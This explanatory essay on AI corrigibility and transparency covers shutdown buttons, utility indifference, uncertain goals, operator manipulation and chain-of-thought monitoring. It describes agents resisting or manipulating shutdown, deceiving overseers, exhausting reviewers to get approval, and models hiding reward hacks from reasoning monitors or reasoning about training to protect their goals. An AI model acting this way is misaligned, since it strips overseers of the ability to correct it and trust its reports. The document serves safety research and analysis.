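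Because of instrumental convergence, most AIs with goals would resist shutdown by default. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why adding a shutdown function to the code doesn't solve this. The function conflicts with the goal the rest of the code serves, so an AI that can edit itself will delete the function, possibly while concealing the change. Designers therefore have to make shutting down part of the AI's goals.

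### Making both positions of the button equally good

Soares and colleagues studied shutdown as a small model of correction in general, and didn't expect anyone to install their button in a real machine. In their model, the programmers have a normal utility function, $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a second function, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function that meets five conditions:

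1. The agent has a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious combination uses $U_N$ while the button is off and $U_S$ once it is on. Suppose Mickey's broom can expect to score at most 0.9 if it keeps running, because the cauldron may leak, but 1 if the button is on and it suspends itself. The broom then has an incentive to get the button pressed. If it can't reach the button itself, it might flood the workshop to frighten Mickey into pressing it.

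Lowering the reward for suspension to 0.5 creates the opposite problem. If Mickey has a 50% chance of pressing the button, the broom expects 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Suppose it could deceive him with some effort, which would lower its score for running to 0.85 but cut the chance of a press to 10%. Deceiving him would then give an expected score of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.815, so the broom would choose to do it.

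Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent to the button's position, a technique known as utility indifference. In the 2017 talk that MIRI published, Soares wrote it as a correction term $\theta$ that the designers add to the score for suspension:

$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a] = 0.9 - 1 = -0.1$$

Suspension is now worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the same as running, so the broom gains nothing by pressing the button, hiding it or influencing Mickey's decision.

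### Why the agent ignores its own button

The correction has to keep up with the agent's prospects. If the broom found a better bucket and could expect 0.95 from running, a fixed $\theta$ would leave suspension at 0.9, and the broom would start to protect itself. Soares and colleagues therefore calculated the term separately for each action *a*:

$$\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

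If *p* is the probability that someone presses the button after action *a*, the agent's expected score is

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] + p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a] + \theta(a)\big) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a]$$

Everything about shutdown cancels out, including *p*, so until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if nobody ever will. If someone does press it, the agent shuts down, provided it still has the code for this, but it has no reason to keep that code.

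Suppose that deleting the shutdown code frees some memory and raises the broom's expected score for running from 0.90 to 0.91. Without the code, the broom can't suspend itself, so its uncorrected score after a press falls from 1 to 0:

| | Keep the code | Delete the code |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Score after a press, before correction | 1 | 0 |
| Correction term | −0.10 | 0.91 |
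| Score after a press, with correction | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The broom deletes the code because the correction term fully compensates it for losing the ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent accepts any such trade, however small the gain and however large the loss. In his talk, Soares said that the agent would approve updates that delete the button's code as "dead code" and would build subagents that ignore the button. If it wrote the control software for heavy construction machinery, it wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command.

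The same formula can give the agent a reason to press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. Since the agent counts only the cases without a press, and the coin lands heads in all of those, the toss now looks worth 10, though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that its programmers press the button for it.

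Arbital describes several attempted repairs. The agent could give the two utility functions fixed weights, as if the chance of a press were always 25%. But if an asteroid had a 99% chance of hitting Earth, the agent would commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hit, and then act as though this had cut the danger to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed that the agent use the true probability of a press and look for an action that is still best given the probability it leads to. In the asteroid case there may be no such action, so the agent would keep switching between actions. In their final version, the agent reasons as if an outside force had set the button, which removes the apparent link between the button and the asteroid. Arbital raises the suspicion that such an agent might end up giving the actual world little or no probability.

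The results are more positive for simple learning programs that can't change their own code. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that a standard Q-learner doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, because it values each situation by the best action it could take next, even if someone then stops it from taking that action. Sarsa, another common method, learns from what actually happens, so it may come to avoid places where people interrupt it, but a small change fixes this. Neither program has to decide whether to keep its own shutdown code, which is where utility indifference fails.

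### Uncertain goals and penalties for manipulation

Making the agent unsure of its goal might keep it correctable. *The off-switch game*, a model summarized in *The Veto Variable* (2026), supports this idea. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 1 point to its user and a 40% chance to it being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the user knows which case is true, letting the user decide has an expected value of 0.6, because the user stops the bad plan. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working.

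This incentive lasts only as long as the robot thinks the user knows something it doesn't. Soares and colleagues also pointed out that the designers may have specified the uncertainty wrongly. They imagined an AI that has to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and tries to find out. If people complain about the opiates, it might switch to stimulants, but it still resists any attempt to stop the drugging by turning it off, because it has no doubt that it should maximize inner satisfaction.

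According to Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, if a sufficiently advanced agent's formula for its goal depends on facts about its programmers, it could take them apart molecule by molecule to learn all of those facts, then carry on without the programmers.

The designers could instead penalize deception, manipulation and blocking the button, but the agent would still benefit from its programmers' false beliefs. It would therefore look for an exotic way to influence them that didn't meet the definition of deception, which is the nearest unblocked strategy again. Soares and colleagues compared the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to deceive or manipulate its programmers or block the button.

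### Stopping what the system has started

Everything so far assumes that the designers can define shutdown. The broom might meet the technical definition of suspension while a helper it built goes on filling the cauldron. An AGI constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of all its machinery at once. If it has to dismantle everything first, parts of it must keep running for hours or days, and somebody has to specify the goal for those parts correctly.

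Yudkowsky's *Abortable plans* (2016) deals with machines that keep working after the AGI has stopped. If an AGI is painting a car pink with self-replicating nanomachines, a shutdown button may suspend the AGI but leave the nanomachines running. An abort button also makes the nanomachines and all their copies destroy themselves. The AGI has to prepare for this before it releases the first nanomachine, so that if the plan is aborted at any point, the work done so far and the abort itself would together have a low impact.

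The self-destruction has to be extremely reliable. If there are a trillion machines and one in a million ignores the command, a million remain. If those can still copy themselves, about twenty doublings would bring them back to a trillion. In the GPU example, an abort can't restore chips that have already melted. When a plan's intended result is irreversible, operators can abort it only before that result begins, so they need to notice any mistake by then.

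### One attitude behind all of it

A single attitude might lead an agent to accept a shutdown button, report honestly and make plans that can be aborted. Arbital calls building such an agent the hard problem of corrigibility. The agent would see itself as its programmers see it, as unfinished and possibly flawed in ways it can't detect. So if its calculations showed that a drastic action was enormously valuable, it would suspect the calculations and ask the programmers. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this behavior, because an uncertain agent averages over the possibilities and takes the action with the best average. The agent must also allow for mistakes in the averaging itself.

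Human values are complicated, but this attitude might have a simple core. Aliens who wanted to build a correctable AI might need the same core, and so might an AI building another AI. Arbital suggests teaching it by having the AI imagine building a smaller AI while making various mistakes, then ask how it would want that AI to behave.

Yudkowsky wouldn't rely on a general principle of corrigibility that developers had only trained into a system. If developers can't write the principle down and check it, they have to judge it by the system's behavior. A system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then interpret the same principle in an extreme way once it is more intelligent. He would rather have many specific safeguards, such as a reflectively stable suspend button and conservative planning, and keep the general principle as a second line of defense. A project rushing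 to carry out a pivotal act before its competitors catch up would have even less time to find a version of the principle that people could check.

### Whether competence works against correction

Yudkowsky believes that correctability goes against what makes an agent competent. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he compared training for it to teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that has learned arithmetic. The system might give that answer on familiar problems, but it would probably fall back on ordinary arithmetic on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, an agent that is good at getting around obstacles will tend to treat shutdown as one more obstacle, so a trained exception for shutdown is fragile.

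In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that this kind of argument needs stronger premises. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals overall. If the agent also values people's wishes, it may lose more by resisting shutdown than it gains. An existential catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an agent might have, which gives the agent a reason to let people stop it from causing one. This reply is less helpful for a task AGI than for other systems, because the plan was to avoid having to teach it most of what people value.

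Paul Christiano took nearly the opposite view to Yudkowsky's. His 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because that is what the overseer wants, so it needs no carefully balanced scores. Christiano thought the necessary predictions were easy, as he did for his genie that predicts its user's answers. If the agent is considering an action precisely because the action would mislead its overseer, it should be able to tell that the overseer would object, and it should get better at this as it becomes more intelligent.

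Christiano also argued that a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible. Even with only a rough idea of what the overseer wants, it can predict that the overseer would prefer it to have a more accurate one. It therefore helps people correct it and tries to build successors that are closer to the overseer's preferences than it is. By contrast, an agent that protects a slightly wrong goal passes the error on to its successors. Christiano compared the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps don't matter much.

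Christiano didn't prove this, and he called it "a bit of a simplification". Some small changes to a mind would still knock it out of the ravine, so the developers have to choose a kind of agent for which such changes are unlikely. He also acknowledged that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against a failure of the learning itself, such as when the agent mispredicts its overseer in an unfamiliar situation. That is a large concession if the agent's main job is a pivotal act. Yudkowsky worried that an AI would reinterpret a principle like corrigibility as it grew more intelligent. Christiano rejected this worry because he expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, while Yudkowsky seemed to picture a rule that the AI would consult. Christiano gave about even odds that people can state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance.

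Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argued in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) develops this into a research plan for large language models. An AI with any other goal has something to protect from correction. If its only goal is for a particular person, its principal, to be able to guide and correct it, it has a reason to stay on only while the principal wants to use it.

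They mean this strictly. In one of their examples, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the AI is serving some other goal. An AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust fails for the same reason. An AI that draws cats on request succeeds, because spoken orders are one of the ways the principal controls it.

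The danger therefore comes from the principal, the people in charge of the AI. Potham and Harms call for certifying these people and for technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever they order. If such limits are part of the AI's goals, corrigibility is no longer its only goal. Like Christiano, they suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, but they present this as a hypothesis. They propose to train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to test whether corrigibility persists at larger sizes, but they report no results yet.

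### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can make a press of their shutdown button more likely, make it less likely or leave the button alone. Thorstad sets out its six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
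- Shifting probability between equally good results makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one.

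Thornley responds by removing the preference. *The Veto Variable* describes the proposed agent as having incomplete preferences and being neutral about how long it runs. For example, it might prefer three paperclips to two if it shuts down after one hour, and ten to nine if it shuts down after two hours. But it has no preference between three paperclips in one hour and ten in two hours.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent considered those two results equally good, a fourth paperclip in the one-hour run would make it prefer that run, giving it a reason to get itself shut down early. An agent that lacks a preference between them can also lack one between four paperclips in one hour and ten in two. The designers therefore don't have to balance the two cases as precisely as $\theta$ does, and the agent doesn't have to be uncertain about its goal.

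The theorem explains why ordinary preferences cause trouble, but it doesn't show that training can produce an agent without them, or that the agent would keep its preferences incomplete if it could change itself. The agent also needs a rule for choosing between options that it doesn't rank. Even if all this works, it addresses only shutdown, and the agent might still deceive its programmers about other things.

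An agent could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by caring whether it had tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat what he picks up on a walk but drops it when asked. The dog's preference seems to change once someone has told him to drop it. Thorstad also argues that researchers' technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that researchers should establish how likely catastrophic resistance is before accepting that loss.

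### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returns to the five conditions from 2015 and proves that no single ordinary reward can meet them in every environment of a certain kind. These environments include a shutdown action, a way for the agent to rewrite its own reward, and disasters that the reward mistakenly favors. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate scores and weights them so that the task can never outweigh safety. The weights below are invented, but they satisfy his conditions if any irreversible step costs at least 0.1 on the caution score:

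| Score | How the agent earns or loses it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 34 |
| Switch access | Loses up to 1 for changing whether the off switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Caution | Loses up to 1 for changing how achievable other goals are | 21 |
| Task | Between −1 and +1 for the work itself | 1 |

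An agent that acts without approval loses 2 × 34 = 68 points, and it could gain back at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 on truthfulness, caution and the task. Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and to do the task as well as these priorities allow.

A second theorem covers many rounds and any helpers the agent creates, which must inherit the same five scores. It limits the probability of a violation even if the agent has learned the scores imperfectly. But its assumptions are very restrictive. Let $\gamma$ be the weight the agent gives to a reward one round later, $\alpha_4$ the weight of caution, and $B_{\max}$ the sum of all five weights when the task score is at most 1. The theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than $2B_{\max}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The margin for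 caution is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is always larger than $4\alpha_4$, because the other three safety scores have higher weights than caution. Hence

$$\alpha_4 > 8\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}$$

The agent must care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the current one. For the same errors and margins, the bound on violations is also more than 400 million times as large for ten rounds as for one, so the ten-round bound is useful only if the agent has learned its scores almost perfectly. An AGI that has to plan a long engineering project is far from meeting these conditions.

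Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent need not be beneficial. His guarantee of benefit assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its plan is worse in expectation than shutdown, and people can't do this reliably with plans they don't understand. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no program can determine in general whether the modified agent will ever misbehave, though a check over a limited number of steps is feasible. The ranking also seems to exclude a pivotal act. With the weights above, a loss of 0.1 on caution lowers the score by 2.1 points, while the task can change it by at most 2. Nayebi doesn't present the framework as a ready-made solution for current language models.

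### What trained models do

Current language models usually stop when an operator tells them to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted seven models in the middle of a task, and none complied every time. The overall rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three settings.

Correcting a model involves retraining it as well as stopping it. The blog post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes what it calls the default plan for alignment. Training leaves a model with a messy collection of goals, so developers look for situations where it behaves badly and train it to behave better in them. The plan depends on the model not resisting. If the model understands its situation and wants to keep its goals, it can hide its faults or make developers think training has removed them.

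A model that did this would have to reason about how training would change it. Højmark and Newman, of the safety laboratory Apollo Research, found such reasoning in October 2026 while reading transcripts of standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3 (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). Although the tests mentioned neither training nor future models, the model occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, where the model had learned to think elaborately about how its developers would score it.

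In the examples in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026), GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. It called resistance to shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". The post also describes an episode in which Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer to a training problem was wrong, but reasoned that training would punish an honest answer.

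These transcripts were selected, and none shows a model defeating a correction. GLM-5.3 appears to have been protecting its willingness to shut down. But the same reasoning could protect a bad goal, and developers who saw only the model's good behavior might be unable to tell which kind of goal it was protecting. A corrigible system would tell its developers what it expected training to do and leave the decision to them.

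### Correction at full power

Soares and colleagues thought that as goals become more complex, programmers become less likely to specify them perfectly "on the first try". Nobody can rehearse a pivotal act, so the people planning one should expect to find something wrong with their first specification. They will need to correct the AGI when it is already powerful enough to carry out the act, and so probably powerful enough to prevent the correction. Testing a weaker version can't show whether the AGI will allow it, since a weak system may accept correction only because it can't think of a way to avoid it.

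MIRI's writers came closer to calling corrigibility a requirement than they did with most of the other properties. Soares and colleagues wrote that failing to make agents corrigible "seems like sufficient reason to give up on a project". They applied this to any agent intended to have significant autonomy, and didn't mention a pivotal act.

Even imperfect correction could greatly reduce the risk. If the first specification has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and the operators correct nine out of ten such flaws in time, the risk falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the flaw and the failure to correct it as independent. In practice, one mistake could cause both, for example if the AGI has learned the wrong idea of who its operators are. The operators also have to recognize the flaw before the nanomachines leave the laboratory, because even a perfectly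 obedient AGI will carry on with a disastrous plan if nobody sees a reason to stop it.

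## Making plans and reasoning understandable to the operators

MIRI's writers hoped that "transparency" would let operators recognize a bad plan in time. The word covers three demands. Operators should understand a plan before the AGI carries it out. The AGI should be able to ask questions and report what it expects without steering the people who answer. Developers should know what each part of the AGI's computation is for.

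A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. A navigation app shows a route that any driver can follow, though few know how the app found it. A programmer may understand every line of a chess program and still be unable to explain why it moved a bishop.

### Plans that people can follow

In Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, the operators give the AGI examples, answers and instructions until it can recognize a finished task and find an acceptable way to complete it. They must then be able to verify, by asking further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

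If the AGI hands over its plan instead of acting on it, the operators have time to examine it. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* divides an agent's work into observing the world, modelling it, forecasting the effects of possible actions, choosing among them and carrying out the choice. A "planning oracle" leaves the last step to people. But the plan still comes from the same search, so if the operators miss something harmful in it, they will cause the harm themselves by carrying it out.

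Judging a plan by its predicted results is also risky. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a search that uses those predictions to find actions whose results look good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what has happened to the real people. The model may contain information about the tampering, but the operators see only the pictures, so they need a way to get that information out of the model.

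Arbital calls planning that people can follow "effable optimization" ("effable" means expressible in language). It lists this as an unsolved problem and explains it only as the opposite of "cognitive uncontainability". *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't knock the board over. The usual cause is greater intelligence, since anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue made could play chess at least as well as it did. A less capable program can also surprise people if it searches options that they have trouble considering.

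In the strong form, people wouldn't recognize the strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of running river water over its surfaces. They wouldn't recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

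A patient teacher could explain these facts, so the operators might learn enough to follow a plan they couldn't have invented. Another Arbital text, *strong uncontainability*, leaves open whether a superintelligence would also have methods that nobody could explain to people, just as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The answer probably depends on the field. People know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no ordinary reagent will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. They know much less about human psychology, and new ways of influencing people have often surprised them. The operators therefore have a better chance of following a plan for building a molecular machine than one for persuading a government.

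Designers could try to make plans effable by requiring every step, and every part of a step, to have a fairly short description in terms the operators already use. This would exclude some effective plans, and perhaps all those that would suffice for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that any output people can fully check is too weak to save the world.

That may be too pessimistic, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. Software can confirm every step of a formal mathematical proof, however hard the proof was to find. But it does so using exact rules for what makes a step valid, and nobody has such rules for judging whether a step in releasing nanomachines is safe.

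### Reporting without steering

If the operators can't follow a plan unaided, the AGI has to explain it. Suppose the designers score each message *m* by how likely it is to make the operator feel that they understand:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m P(\text{operator reports understanding} \mid m)$$

The true contents of the plan don't appear in this formula, so the AGI is optimizing the operator's state of mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accurate 200-page explanation satisfies 40% of operators, while a simple but misleading story satisfies 95%. The AGI will tell the misleading story, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. Replacing the operator's report with a comprehension test leaves the same problem, because the AGI would then look for whatever message produced the best test answers. Arbital therefore calls for a way to explain things to programmers without "putting the programmers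 inside an argmax".

Arbital's *User maximization* generalizes the point. If designers tell an AI to optimize some quantity, and that quantity depends partly on what a user does, they have told it to optimize the user. Suppose an AGI chooses its policy *p* to maximize the chance that it carries out its instructions *I*:

$$\max_p P(\text{the AGI carries out } I(p) \mid p)$$

The instructions, *I*, depend on *p* because the AGI can influence what people ask for. If it has a 60% chance of painting every car on Earth pink and a 99% chance of painting just one, it can improve its chance of success by persuading its users to want one pink car. The designers could remove this incentive by fixing *I* as the order the users have already given. But the AGI may still need their permission for a dangerous step or their help with a difficult one. Yudkowsky writes in *User manipulation* that an AGI has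 a default incentive to optimize its users whenever they are involved in getting something it wants.

Even a question about what the AGI would do can lead it to plan how to influence its programmers. Yudkowsky listed "epistemic-only hypotheticals" among the open problems for a task AGI. If someone asks how it might paint cars pink, it should work out an answer without planning how to persuade the programmer to paint things pink.

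It would be safer if the operators could read the plan directly. If the AGI planned in concepts close to theirs, they could inspect what the planner actually used, without having to reward the AGI for convincing them. This requires understanding the AGI's computation, so getting honest reports also depends on making the AGI intelligible.

### What to ask and how often

An AGI that consults its operators has to choose what to show them. According to *user querying*, an Arbital list of the difficulties, the AGI's test for "potentially bad" has to catch everything that is actually bad, and the operators have to recognize the bad items when they see them. A broad test is more likely to catch everything, but it produces more questions than anyone can answer. In the list's example, the test is so broad that the user can check only the top 1,000 items, and 10% of the time something actually bad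 is not among them. Even a user who never makes a mistake would then miss it.

The order of the questions therefore matters a lot. Sorting by size would put the intended effects of a pivotal act at the top. Sorting by expected harm would be better, since a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a billion people (100,000 expected deaths) would come before an even chance of killing 200 (100 expected deaths). But the AGI would have to be able to estimate harm, which is much of what low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. Putting the plan's least familiar steps first would require less knowledge of human values, though most steps in an unprecedented task would be unfamiliar.

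The AGI could also get approval by exhausting the operators. Suppose they wrongly approve a dangerous plan 1% of the time, and the AGI submits *n* different versions. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they approve at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

which is 63% for 100 versions and 95% for 300. Tired people would do worse. The versions also wouldn't be random, because each refusal shows the AGI what the operators notice. If it learns to avoid whatever they label bad, it is left with the harmless plans and the harmful ones they fail to recognize, which is the nearest unblocked strategy again. It might even learn to avoid raising the question at all.

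Anything the operators haven't had time to check should count as refused. The AGI should have a small, fixed number of submissions, and should abandon the task when it has used them up instead of trying further variations. The designers could also have it prefer plans that raise few questions.

An AGI's answers are no help to operators who can't understand them. A Go professional may be unable to explain to an amateur why a move is bad, and AlphaGo might have had the same trouble explaining moves to the professional. An amateur who accepts the professional's judgment anyway is just trusting the professional. Arbital suggests that in such cases designers might as well forbid everything potentially bad instead of having the AGI ask pointless questions.

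### Separating the questioner from the planner

An AGI could check its own plans before showing them to anyone. In the natural design, one program searches for a plan that both works and meets its safety criteria. If those criteria fail to rule out some unsafe plans, the search will tend to find those plans, and a second check using the same criteria will miss them too.

The alternative is a planner and a questioner that work differently and have different jobs:

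1. The planner looks for an adequate way to complete a small part of the task, and considers only a short period, such as one day.
2. The questioner takes the finished plan and considers a longer period. It answers a narrow question, such as whether the plan will have large effects over the next year, with a yes or a no.
3. If the answer is yes, the system stops and alerts the operators. The planner doesn't receive the answer and can't revise its plan to get a better one.

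The questioner can safely be somewhat more powerful than the planner. It can look further ahead because it only raises alarms, whereas a planner that looked a year ahead could also plan a year ahead.

It is essential to withhold the answers from the planner, because otherwise it could search for a dangerous plan that passes. Suppose the questioner misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. A single dangerous plan produced without regard to the questioner has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the planner can test 10,000 dangerous variations, it will find about ten that pass, when one would be enough.

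The operators can recreate this problem by hand if they rerun the planner whenever the alarm sounds, because they are then also searching for a plan that gets past the questioner, only more slowly. After a few alarms, they should stop and find the cause, which requires looking inside the planner.

### White-boxed understanding

MIRI made its strongest demand for transparency in the 2017 strategy, in the step about the project that builds the first aligned AGI. MIRI expected such a project to owe its success partly to "a strong white-boxed system understanding", in contrast to a black box, which people know only by what goes in and comes out. The demand has several parts:

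- Before building the system, developers understand how it breaks down and solves particular cognitive problems, what kinds of problems its parts work on and how all the parts interact.
- They can give a reasonable account of how the system allocates all of its "AGI-grade computation". MIRI didn't define this phrase, but it presumably excludes routine code such as the software that saves files.
- They can state and check every basic assumption behind their account of why the system is aligned and effective.
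- They change the system only in ways that preserve this understanding. After each change, they must still be able to explain what problem any given slice of the system is solving, and why the parts are safe and effective together.

MIRI took its model for understandable plans and reasoning from computer security. The builders of a secure program design it so that an expert can give a short explanation of why it has no unforeseen weaknesses, rather than trying to list every possible attack.

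White-boxed understanding is the clearest case of a property that MIRI stated as a condition of its plan. In the 2017 text, MIRI wrote that developers "need to be able" to give the account, though it qualified this as its current understanding of the problem and allowed for less likely routes to success. Arbital, by contrast, presents low impact and mild optimization as promising research topics, and conservatism as one possible component.

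Operators need to understand the AGI's plans and reasoning because a pivotal task weakens the other kinds of evidence. They may be unable to check all the consequences of the AGI's plan, tests of weaker systems are inconclusive, and nobody can rehearse the real task, so the remaining evidence is about the AGI itself. MIRI noted on Arbital that anyone who builds an agent must usually approve its design without knowing exactly what it will choose. To do that responsibly, they need to know the design.

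Several other properties depend on the same knowledge. Developers can't confirm that a behaviorist genie isn't modelling people unless they can recognize such a model inside it. They also can't be sure that an AGI is a mild optimizer if some subprocess might be maximizing a quantity they don't know about. They have to know which capabilities the system has to keep them to a minimum. The rule about changes matters for the same reason, since another week of training could make the developers' account of the system false.

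Christiano put less weight on this kind of understanding. In the comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, he wanted to turn nearly all of them into learning problems. For example, an AI would learn from its users' judgments to avoid large side effects. He argued that learned methods had a better record than hand-coded ones, and that it was an empirical question which problems learning could solve. The person who replied said the evidence might not arrive until it was too late to use, and suggested that the two also disagreed about transparency itself and about how likely people are "to die like squirrels" if they use a system whose workings they don't understand even abstractly. That person was willing to try both approaches in parallel, but Christiano wanted to set everything up as a learning problem first, and only then consider separate work on the parts likely to be hardest.

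### What developers can see in current models

As Christiano expected, AI developers have since moved toward systems that learn almost everything. Training sets the billions of numbers in a large language model, and no developer can say what they all do.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained model reaches its answers. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, arrived at particular answers. They got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts, and even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It took a person a few hours to understand how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words.

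The quarter is a share of prompts, not of computation, so the research falls even further short of MIRI's "all" than one quarter would. At three hours for every thirty words, a 300-page plan of 90,000 words would take 9,000 hours, or about four and a half years of full-time work. Better tools may shorten this considerably. But MIRI wanted developers to understand the system before they built it and after every change, whereas these researchers started with a finished model and partly explained it.

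Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning, and developers commonly have a second AI model read it for signs of trouble. But nothing guarantees that the text includes everything that led to the answer.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google also described a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacks" to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The run wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

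| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks it didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If it had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, the number it took silently would have risen from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence. Google gave the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

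Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of failure in 2022, when he warned that optimizing against the thoughts people can read also optimizes against their ability to read them. Arbital calls it "cognitive steganography" when an AI deliberately hides its thinking from its programmers. Google's results can be explained without deliberate hiding, because the penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts and it learned to mention them less.

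Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. This ability makes a model's reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing, even though the model may not use it to hide anything. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports more broadly that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

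### The value of a partial view

Incomplete transparency can still prevent a good deal of harm. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts. Apollo Research learned only from what GLM-5.3 wrote that it sometimes considers how its behaviour will shape future models. Some checks, such as detecting forbidden thoughts about people, require much less than a full account of the computation.

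Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that discovering a moderately powerful system's plan to kill everyone doesn't show anyone how to build a more powerful system without such a plan. But the discovery does give the developers a reason to stop, and evidence to show other people. They lose this benefit if they respond to each alarm by training the system not to set it off, because the system may then keep the plan without triggering an alarm.

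How much a partial view is worth depends on how many chances the developers get. Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut that a model mentions and none of the others. At Google's final rate, it misses any one shortcut 36.4% of the time. If the model takes five, and whether it mentions one has no bearing on the others, the chance that the monitor misses them all is

$$0.364^5 \approx 0.006$$

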